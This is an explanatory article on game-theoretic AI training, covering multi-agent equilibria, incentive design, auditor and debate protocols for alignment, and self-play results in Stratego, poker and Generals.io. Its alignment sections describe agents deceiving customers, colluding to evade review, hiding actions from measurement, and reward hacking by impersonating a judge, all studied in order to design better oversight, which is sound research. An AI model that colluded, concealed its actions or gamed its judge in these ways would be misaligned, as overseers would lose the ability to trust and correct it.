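| One outcome left after removing dominated actions | Approaches that outcome under regret matching and similar rules | Reaches that outcome under the same rules |
| Any finite game | Joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria under low-regret rules, possibly without settling | No general guarantee; can converge from nearby to strict equilibria and to some mixed ones |

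## When an equilibrium suits the agents but not the designer

Training can reach an exact equilibrium and still produce an outcome the designer doesn't want. In the prisoner's dilemma, a better learning algorithm only reaches mutual defection sooner. What the designer can do about a bad equilibrium depends on what causes the problem.

### A shared resource

Suppose n agents draw on a shared resource, such as a fishing ground or a computing cluster. Each takes an amount x and earns x(12 − T), where T is the total they all take. Every extra unit therefore makes the other units less valuable.

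If one of two agents takes x and the other takes y, the first earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest at x = (12 − y)/2. Both agents meet this condition when each takes 4. T is then 8, each unit is worth 4, and each agent earns 16, for a total payoff of 32. A single controller would maximise T(12 − T) by taking 6, for a payoff of 36. The two agents take more than this because each gets the full value of an extra unit but bears only part of the resulting loss in value of the other units.

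With n agents, each takes 12/(n + 1) in equilibrium, and the total payoff is 144n/(n + 1)². With nine agents, each takes 1.2 and the total payoff falls to 12.96.

The price of anarchy is the best possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. This game has only one equilibrium, so the ratio is 36/32 = 1.125 for two agents and 36/12.96 ≈ 2.78 for nine, and it keeps growing as more agents join. In other games the ratio has an upper limit. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if many drivers choose their own routes and delays rise linearly with traffic, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum.

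The price of anarchy counts only the agents' payoffs, which may not be what the designer cares about. The same formula describes two sellers if T is the quantity they sell and 12 − T is the price. Customers pay 4 per unit in equilibrium, but would pay 6 if the sellers maximised their joint profit. A designer who cares about the customers would prefer the equilibrium.

### Five ways to go wrong

In the model as it stands, the loss comes from the game alone, not from a badly specified reward. Two fishing companies may each want their own agent to earn as much as possible, and each gets an agent that does so. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve, and argue that its equilibria can harm all of those people. A company can't fix this by itself. If its agent takes only 3, the other agent's best response is to take 4.5,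 and the restrained agent earns 13.5 while its rival earns 20.25.

A misspecified reward can do far more damage when agents compete. Suppose each unit taken also causes harm of 3 that the rewards leave out, so the true value is T(9 − T). This value peaks at 20.25, when the total is 4.5. A single agent trained on the flawed reward takes 6, which lowers the value by 2.25. Two agents trained on the correct reward also take 6 in total, with the same loss. Two agents trained on the flawed reward take 8, and the loss rises to 12.25, because it equals the square of the excess over 4.5. A flaw that looked tolerable in single-agent tests may be serious once several agents share the resource.

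Competition can also give an agent a reason to exploit a flaw in its reward that a lone agent would ignore. Suppose two sales assistants share ten customers, and the designer rewards each for its sales. If both are honest, each gets five customers. An assistant that exaggerates against an honest rival gets eight, and if both exaggerate, each gets five again. In equilibrium both exaggerate and mislead all ten customers, though neither sells more than if both were honest. An assistant without a rival would get all ten customers without exaggerating, so it would have no reason to mislead them.

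Sometimes the rewards are adequate but training ends in the wrong equilibrium. If the two agents meet repeatedly and remember the past, they can each take 3 and threaten to take 4 forever if the other takes more. Each agent then earns 18 a round. The best deviation is to take 4.5, which earns 20.25 once and 16 in every later round, so this strategy is an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.53. Taking 4 in every round is also an equilibrium, as are many other patterns, by the folk theorem. A different starting policy might lead to a better equilibrium without any change to the rewards.

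Agents that the designer has set to check each other may do better by colluding. Suppose two coding agents alternate between writing and reviewing. A shortcut gains the writer 3 points, but if the reviewer reports it, the writer loses 5 and the reviewer gains 1. If reviewers always report shortcuts, a writer who takes one loses 2 points overall, so neither agent does. But if both let shortcuts pass, each gains 3 points every second round. A reviewer who breaks this arrangement gains 1 point once and loses all those later gains, so colluding is an equilibrium for any discount factor above about 0.3. Pricing algorithms can sustain high prices in the same way.

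Finally, the trained policies may pursue something other than their rewards, in which case they are not playing the game the designer analysed. A network that trained only in pairs may have learned to always take 4. If the designer puts three copies on the same resource, they take 12 in total and earn nothing, whereas in the three-agent equilibrium each would take 3 and their total payoff would be 27. A policy that would have adjusted to a third agent would have looked the same during training.

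### Charging for the harm

The classic remedy for the shared resource, dating back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is to charge each agent for the harm it does to others. With a charge of 3 per unit, an agent earns x(12 − T) − 3x, or x(9 − T). Its best response to a partner who takes y is (9 − y)/2, so two agents take 3 each. T is then 6, and the resource yields the full 36, half of which goes to charges. In training, the designer's program simply subtracts the charge from each agent's reward.

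The right charge is 3 because, at the best total, the other agent holds 3 units, and one more unit lowers the value of each by 1. With nine agents the right charge would be 5.33, but a charge of 3 would still raise their total payoff from 12.96 to about 31.6, so an imprecise charge can help considerably.

The charge must depend on what the agent does, because an agent that paid a flat fee every round would keep taking 4. Some training algorithms can accidentally turn a penalty into a flat fee. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, subtract penalties for exploitability, collusion and harm to outsiders from a language model's reward. Their algorithm compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so a penalty that is equal for every attempt lowers the average by the same amount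 and has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues identify this problem and say they solve it by computing the exploitability penalty separately for each attempt, but their pseudocode still subtracts one shared penalty, which would cancel out.

A charge also fails if agents can act where nobody measures them. If an agent can hide the units it takes at an extra cost of 1 each, hiding a unit is cheaper than paying the charge of 3, so both agents hide everything. Each takes 3.67, and their total payoff after the cost of hiding is about 26.9, less than the 32 they had with no charge. The designer's records show that nobody is taking anything. Raising the cost of hiding to 3 restores the optimum, while raising the charge doesn't help. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach a similar conclusion about audits: when agents can erase the evidence,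 deterring them requires reducing their gains or making concealment more costly.

Madmon and Tennenholtz favour mediation, in which a third party changes the agents' game. In the shared-resource model, a mediator could offer to act for any agent that joins. It takes 3 for each agent if both join, but 4 if only one does. If one agent joins, the other earns 18 by joining too and at most 16 by staying out, so both joining is an equilibrium. No charge is necessary, but the mediator must be able to stop agents that join from taking more themselves.

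### Paying models to predict each other

Mechanism design generalises these remedies. It starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that make it an equilibrium, rather than taking the rules as given. The usual difficulty is that agents have private information. A second-price auction addresses this by having the highest bidder win but pay the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is never worse than any other bid, and the seller learns the values without having to trust the bidders.

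*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) adapts mechanism design to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. In its framework, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. One of the paper's mechanisms rewards each agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report.

In their worked example, the world is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state. In the good state, two agents both see a high signal. In the bad state, one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal and the other sees a high one. The designer wants both agents to go ahead in the good state and hold back in the bad one, but each agent always prefers to go ahead. An agent that sees a low signal therefore has a motive to hide it.

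The mechanism asks both agents for their signals and tells them to go ahead only if both report high. Each report implies a prediction about the other agent. An agent with a high signal should think that the other has a high signal with probability 2/3, while an agent with a low signal should be certain of it. The mechanism scores this prediction by doubling the probability it gave to the other agent's actual report and subtracting the sum of the squares of its probabilities. The scores are:

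| Own report | Other reports high | Other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a low signal gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for lying. An agent with a high signal averages 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases, and the designer can multiply the scores to make this advantage as large as needed. The rest of the reward cancels the agent's gain from going ahead and imposes an unlimited penalty for disobeying.

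Bergemann and colleagues prove that this construction can implement any plan the agents can carry out. The result requires that agents with different private information hold different beliefs about the others, that the designer knows those beliefs exactly, and that rewards have no upper limit. The last condition is easier to meet with AI than with people, because rewards in training cost nothing.

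The theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium but doesn't rule out others. In the example, suppose one agent always reports low and the other always reports high, whatever they see. Neither gains by switching. The agent that always reports low gets a score of 1, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. The reports contain no information, and both agents always hold back, which is right only half the time. So the mechanism may replace a problem of bad incentives with one of equilibrium selection.

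Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related method that doesn't require the designer to know the agents' beliefs. A separate language model, the "expert", estimates how likely another model's answer is before and after seeing the answer under evaluation. The score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If all models share the same beliefs about how their answers relate, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, provided the pools of models and experts are large and varied enough. Worse equilibria remain possible, because if the other models all give a stock answer, an informative answer does not help the expert predict them.

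In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive recovered most of its lost truthfulness when trained on high- and low-scoring answers. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. This is encouraging evidence that a weak model can help train a stronger one, but a single round of this training doesn't show that models would stay honest under long optimisation against the score.

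Bergemann and colleagues also study a weak monitor that can see a strong agent's bias but has a bias of its own. Suppose the designer wants an action to match a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor would like it to be 0.1 too high. If the monitor can only approve or veto, it approves an unbiased agent, and the designer loses nothing. It also approves an agent that overshoots by 0.3, for a squared error of 0.09. If the monitor can set the agent's rewards freely, it makes either agent overshoot by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. The extra power therefore helps the designer with the biased agent but hurts with the unbiased one. Bergemann and colleagues show that a carefully limited menu of rewards can remove the error, because misreporting the agent's bias would sometimes lead the agent to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. The designer needs to know only a limit on the monitor's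 bias, but the monitor must identify the agent's bias correctly.

### Solvers and auditors

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from Elad Hazan's group at Princeton, starts from Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the punishment. The group trains one model, the solver, to answer questions and another, the auditor, to decide when to check the answers. Both respond to rewards, so how often the auditor checks is part of the equilibrium.

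Suppose a solver gains 2 from a persuasive but wrong answer and loses 10 if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns 4 for each wrong answer it catches, pays 1 for every audit, and pays another 1 if the answer was right. In the only equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent:

- The auditor checks 2/10 = 20% of answers, so that cheating gains the solver nothing.
- The solver is honest with probability (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 60%, so that auditing gains the auditor nothing.

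If the designer doubles the solver's penalty to 20, audits fall to 10% but honesty stays at 60%, so the heavier penalty only saves the auditor work. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 4 to 9 increases honesty to 80%, though most people would try the heavier penalty first.

Play may not settle at this equilibrium, and the designer would prefer that the solver always be honest and the auditor never check, which isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller tries eight sets of rewards and increasingly picks those that have led to good results by the designer's measure.

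They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver could submit a program or abstain, and the auditor could write a test to break the program. With changing rewards, wrong submissions fell from 62% to 29% of samples, but they stayed near 60% in the runs with fixed rewards. In one of the fixed-reward runs, the auditor stopped checking as the solver improved, as the theory predicts, and about halfway through training it declined to test 99.7% of the time. On a new set of problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems because it abstained much more often. Each result comes from a single training run.

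Solvers and auditors might also collude. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026), Hazan proposes rewarding auditors well and auditing them too. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random fraction of the rest, so that both models can be penalized for a missed error. If the judge is accurate and reviews 5% of unflagged answers, a penalty above 40 outweighs a temptation of 2, even if the auditor never flags anything. The guarantee weakens if the judge makes mistakes, and the researchers haven't tested this version.

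### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question before a human or AI judge. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters have nothing to gain by colluding. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the equilibrium and let the judge settle questions too difficult to answer alone. In a debate about a large piece of code, for example, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to the installed version of a software library, which the judge can look up.

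The 2018 paper proved that when the debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without debate, a judge who reads a single written proof can settle only questions in NP, which most theorists believe is much smaller. But optimal play may require unlimited computing power.

With realistic debaters, a dishonest one can exploit this gap. Suppose it claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, but the honest debater can't tell which range contains a factor without factoring the number. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose in early experiments with human debaters. A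 2024 protocol avoids the problem, but only by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
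3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It earns a reward only if it gets the direction right.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a human can check.

If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't reliably point to an error in those probabilities, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

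The main theorem shows that an honest prover can secure a positive payoff against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is "stable". An argument is stable with constant ρ if giving each subclaim a small probability ε of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, the case for a drug that two thirds of studies support is stable with ρ = 4, if the conclusion depends on what most studies found. The theorem also shows that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's payoff low even if the argument is unstable. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a correct answer rather than risk accepting a false one. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

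The prover therefore answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every sufficiently accurate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The required accuracy is high. With ρ = 4, five levels of subclaims and payoffs from −1 to 1, a guarantee of 90% correct answers requires training to come within about five millionths of equilibrium. The conditions on the prover's arguments may fail on only about five questions in a million. The estimator's computation also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, reaching a factor of about a billion for ten. These are worst-case bounds and results may be better in practice, but the theorem guarantees little for training that gets only roughly close to equilibrium.

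Early tests of debate gave mixed results, and most did not train the debaters by reinforcement learning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the fraction of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer without true answers would have less need to know when to stop training.

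This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's comments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long comments, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training with current models. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that the final human check is correct. If the judge is fallible, the equilibrium favours whatever persuades the judge, and competition drives both debaters towards that. The test also covered only mathematics, where the correct answer is clear. A judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions of value or policy.

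### Do trained agents pursue their incentives?

The main objection to all these designs is that they work only if agents respond to incentives. Newsroom America reports that Helen Qu, a researcher at the Flatiron Institute, questioned whether it is reasonable to assume that AI models do. Stephen Morris, one of the three economists behind the peer-scoring proposal, replied that AI systems aren't rational, but that treating them as if they were may still help predict and control them.

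In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent's payoff is its own preference plus the designer's reward. The agent may want things the designer doesn't know about, but it must value the reward enough that a large one outweighs everything else. Increasing the reward has no effect on a trained policy that doesn't value it.

They offer three ways to understand an AI system's preferences. On the literal reading, its preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Agarwal and colleagues similarly call a behaviour "incentivised" only if the training signal makes it more likely. I think this is a good answer for training, since a charge of 3 per unit changes which actions the algorithm reinforces. But we can't use it to predict what the network will do once training stops, as with the policy that had learned to take 4.

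On the metaphorical reading, preferences are a compact description of stable choices. Language models' choices become more consistent as the models grow, but a consistent agent does not necessarily pursue the designer's reward. The same is true on the third reading, which treats rationality as a standard that competition will push AI systems towards. A coherent agent with some other goal might behave well only while it expects somebody to check.

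Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that training incentives can override a contrary instruction. They prompted the solver to give wrong answers while training it to win the judge's approval, and accuracy still peaked near its usual level. They call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal the model acquired in earlier training.

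After training, a designer could try to appeal to what the system already wants. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes shaping an AI's motivations from making good behaviour more attractive given the motivations it already has. The second approach could work on a system that is indifferent to its training reward, but the designer would have to know what the system wants and be able to provide it.

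## Match results of systems trained by self-play

The convergence proofs do not cover the neural networks that developers train, so researchers can find out only by experiment whether self-play gets near an equilibrium in a large game. Most of the evidence comes from matches against people and other programs. A few studies measure exploitability directly, in games just small enough for a computer to find the best response.

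### Search and self-play, from backgammon to poker

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its network estimated each side's chance of winning, and after every move the program adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one. One version lost a 40-game match against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Plain self-play probably worked in backgammon partly because the dice kept the games varied.

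Players see the whole position in chess and Go, so every position has a best move and an equilibrium policy needs no randomness. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) combined self-play with search in these games. Its network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search looked ahead along the suggested lines. Training shifted the network towards the moves the search selected, which made the next search stronger. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

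Looking ahead is harder when players have hidden cards. The value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards, because opponents fold to a player who bets only with strong hands. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm therefore based their poker programs Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019) on counterfactual regret minimisation. Each program started with a rough strategy for a simplified game that merged similar hands and bet sizes. During play, it solved the current part of the game again in more detail, considering every hand the opponents might hold.

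Libratus played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals and won about 15 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Pluribus played the six-player game against five professionals at a time. It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

### Growing a pool of policies

Another approach computes an equilibrium among a growing pool of strategies. The double-oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, starts with one strategy per player. In each round, it finds an equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may use only strategies from the pool. It then computes each player's best response to that equilibrium, drawn from all strategies in the full game, and adds it to the pool. Once neither player can gain by switching to a best response, the equilibrium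 of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

If the pool for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock, the method adds paper, which is the best response. With rock and paper in the pool, both players choose paper, so the method adds scissors. It finds the equal mix of rock, paper and scissors only after all three are in the pool.

The double oracle method saves work when good play requires only a few of the possible strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough to reach strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. But they constructed games in which the method is extremely slow. In one, both players secretly choose a whole number. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both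 players choose the largest number allowed. But the best response to any smaller number is the next one up, so the largest number in the pool of strategies rises by at most one per round. If the players choose 20-digit binary numbers, one digit at a time, the method needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average from a random start.

In Go or StarCraft nobody can compute an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They call the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

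1. Each player's pool starts with a single policy that acts at random.
2. The program simulates games between the policies in the pools and records the average payoffs in a table.
3. A solver uses the table to choose a mixture of policies for each player.
4. Each player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures, adds it to the pool, and returns to step 2.

The kind of learning depends on how the solver weights the policies in the pool. If it puts all the weight on the newest policy, each policy learns only to beat the one before. Equal weights give a version of fictitious play, and weights taken from an equilibrium of the payoff table give the double-oracle method. Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy at least a small weight, because a policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may play very badly in situations that the mixture avoids.

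"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" measured how badly agents overfit to the partners they trained with. In a laser-tag game on a small map, two agents from the same ordinary training run earned a combined 30.4 points a game. Agents from separate runs of the same program earned 20.0, or 34% less. On a larger map, where the agents saw less of the game, the loss was 72%. A parallel version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%. In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability at first fell faster than that of neural fictitious play, but then levelled off at a higher value.

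One weakness of PSRO is that the solver uses only the results of matches between the pool's members. Suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors contains rock and paper. The equilibrium between them is to play paper every time, which loses 1 point a round to scissors. A mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper loses at most 1/3 of a point a round on average to any opponent. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge a pool by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve, which is 1/3 here.

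Zhang and colleagues prove that for any solver that uses only the payoffs within the pool, and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must first add every strategy. In such a game with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that mixes three of them, PSRO would need at least 99 rounds, while a solver with the payoffs of the whole game could finish in five. Zhang and colleagues therefore train several candidate policies in each round, estimate how exploitable the pool would be after adding each one, and keep the one with the lowest estimate. In their tests, this method reached lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods with the same amount of simulated play.

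### Games of skill and the need for variety

Training against a varied pool of opponents often works in games that people play, though worst-case proofs don't explain why. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in these games form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do. The top is widest in the middle, because there are many mediocre ways to play, and narrows towards the best and worst strategies.

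A theorem applies to games in which each player can send n bits of information through its moves before either side has lost the chance to win. For any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, such a game contains strategies that produce it. Each strategy uses its early moves to announce which one it is, and the two players then act out the result that the pattern prescribes. In Go, players can exchange at least 1,000 bits, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. A developer can't cover all of these strategies, and most are useless because they lose on purpose to particular opponents.

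The narrowing towards the top is an empirical claim. Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying the depth and random seeds of standard search programs, and found the predicted shape. They then simulated learning with pools of different sizes. At each step, the weakest player that beat the pool on average replaced the pool's oldest member. Learning with small pools went in cycles, but above a critical size nearly every run reached the strongest players. A pool of one was enough in an artificial game with no cycles, while no pool was large enough in another made entirely of cycles.

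A system may need less variety in its pool of opponents if it starts with stronger strategies. AlphaZero's search avoids many weak strategies from the beginning, which may be why ordinary self-play was enough. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II, started by imitating human games and then trained in a large league of agents. Its main agents played against past and present members of the league. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official ladder.

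The account was written after these successes, and the measured shape depends on which players the researchers sampled. The account also counts only strategies that never randomise. A single network that randomises its moves can represent many of these strategies at once, so keeping it random may provide some of the variety that AlphaStar needed a league to get. The two strongest recent results for games with hidden information fit this idea, because neither system trained against a pool of opponents.

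### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the weaker one leaves the board. A hold'em player can have only 1,326 hands, but a Stratego army can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, so a program can't consider every possible arrangement as Libratus did every possible hand.

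DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego without search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with Regularized Nash Dynamics, the moving-reference method that removes the shift caused by regularisation. Because the network gave even terrible moves a small probability, they also trained it to drop unlikely moves and filtered out obvious mistakes during play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and ranked third there.

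In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) question how much DeepNash's record on Gravon shows. Most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and its opponents did not know that they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Sokota and colleagues were building a rival program, but these facts can be checked. They offered to arrange a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

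Ataraxos, the system built by Sokota and colleagues, also learns entirely from self-play. One network places the pieces and another chooses the moves. The key to training them was to start with strong regularisation and large updates, so that the policy improved quickly without cycling, and then to reduce both together, as the theory of zero-sum games recommends. When the researchers reduced the regularisation too fast, the policy improved rapidly at first but soon lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

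Ataraxos also uses search, which Perolat and colleagues had ruled out for Stratego as intractable. After self-play training ended, Sokota and colleagues trained a third network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos:

1. Draws a sample of possible boards from this network's guesses.
2. Tries the candidate moves on these boards, plays up to 40 moves ahead with its own policy for both sides, and estimates who is winning.
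3. Applies one more regularised update to its policy, for this decision only, and draws its move from the result.

The search takes a little over a second and raises the system's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, enough to score about 67% against the version without search. The search also needs regularisation. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the updated policy close to the trained one, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the version without search. The search uses the network itself as the simulated opponent, and without the term Ataraxos learned to exploit the network's quirks, which other opponents don't share.

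In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with the most titles of any player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses between games and reuse any he found. He earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Visitors to that year's world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2.

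Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Part of the saving came from a faster game simulator, but Ataraxos also needed far fewer training games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

### Plain self-play in Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a grid and try to capture the opposing general. They see only the squares next to their own territory, and both sides move at the same time, twice a second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) examines whether a system could play at the top level with an even simpler training method than Ataraxos's. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had used the standard policy-gradient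 algorithm PPO, but its developers also added games against past versions of the system and hand-designed rewards for progress during the game.

The Generals.io agent trained with PPO against its current self only, with a reward for winning, a penalty for losing and nothing in between. A bonus for randomness served as the regulariser. Straka and colleagues made early training easier only by starting the two generals close together, since an agent moving at random almost never finds a distant general. They moved the generals further apart as the agent improved. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

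The agent then played on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human. The second result is less certain, since two equal players would produce a record at least that lopsided in the agent's favour about 3% of the time. Some of the agent's advantage may also come from never wasting a half-second turn, which reflects speed more than strategy.

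Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training rounds instead of the last policy. Sokota and colleagues had also tried this. The theorems about average play don't cover averaged weights, but once training was well under way, the averaged network was ahead of the latest one by 65 Elo points on average, and by 32 at the last comparison.

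The two teams' results differ on how carefully the schedule must be set. In tests, Ataraxos trained less well when regularisation or update size stayed constant. Straka and colleagues also reduced both during training, but found that three quite different schedules gave similar results. They suspect that the starting and final values matter more than how the values change in between, although they ran each schedule only once.

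### What a winning record implies

In a fair two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. A policy that loses to some opponent over enough games to rule out bad luck is therefore not an equilibrium policy, and a best response to it would win at least as much as that opponent did. A winning record does not limit how exploitable the winner could be.

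Ataraxos averaged 0.7 a game over 20 games against Niemeijer, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If these games were typical, someone who knew exactly how Niemeijer played could expect to average at least about that much against him. The match does not show how much someone who knew exactly how Ataraxos plays could win against it.

Suppose a program plays perfectly except in one rare type of position, where it always loses. If human opponents reach such a position by accident in one game out of 1,000, the chance of seeing the flaw in a 20-game match is about 2%. But an opponent who knows about the flaw and can steer every game into such a position will win every time. Go programs far stronger than any human have lost in much the same way to opponents trained against them.

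Some matches test for such flaws more thoroughly than others. Niemeijer had three weeks, a fixed opponent and a reason to search, whereas DeepNash's opponents on Gravon did not know there was anything to search for. Mithraaaa had more opportunities to find flaws than any of them, playing 256 games against the Generals.io agent. But even a dedicated human can try only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies. These results make it unlikely that the systems have weaknesses a strong player would come across in ordinary play, but they are much weaker evidence against weaknesses that a computer could find in millions of games.

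Rankings based on matches between programs can also depend on which opponents the tester chose. This happens when program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Exploitability avoids this problem because it measures each policy against the opponent that does best against it.

### Exploitability in games small enough to solve

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five mid-sized games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. One is the bluffing game liar's dice, and the others are small-board versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has 6 to 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

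The study compared seven learning algorithms. For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues first tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the five best with ten new seeds each, for about 7,000 training runs in all. Three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including PPO, did about equally well, and no other method beat them. The method based on counterfactual regret minimisation was never competitive. PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In one version of Hex, it found an exact equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings.

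This was surprising because many researchers had assumed that plain policy-gradient methods don't work in games with hidden information and had used them only as weak baselines. But the three methods are not entirely naive, since all of them limit the size of each update, and Rudolph and colleagues used much more regularisation than is usual in single-agent problems. As the theory of zero-sum games predicts, this can keep self-play from cycling.

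The comparison has limits, most of which Rudolph and colleagues point out. Four of the games are similar, and dozens of newer PSRO variants might do better than the original version. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was apparently still falling. The team expected policy gradients to perform best, and four of its members also worked on Ataraxos. The Generals.io agent is useful evidence partly because it comes from a different group.

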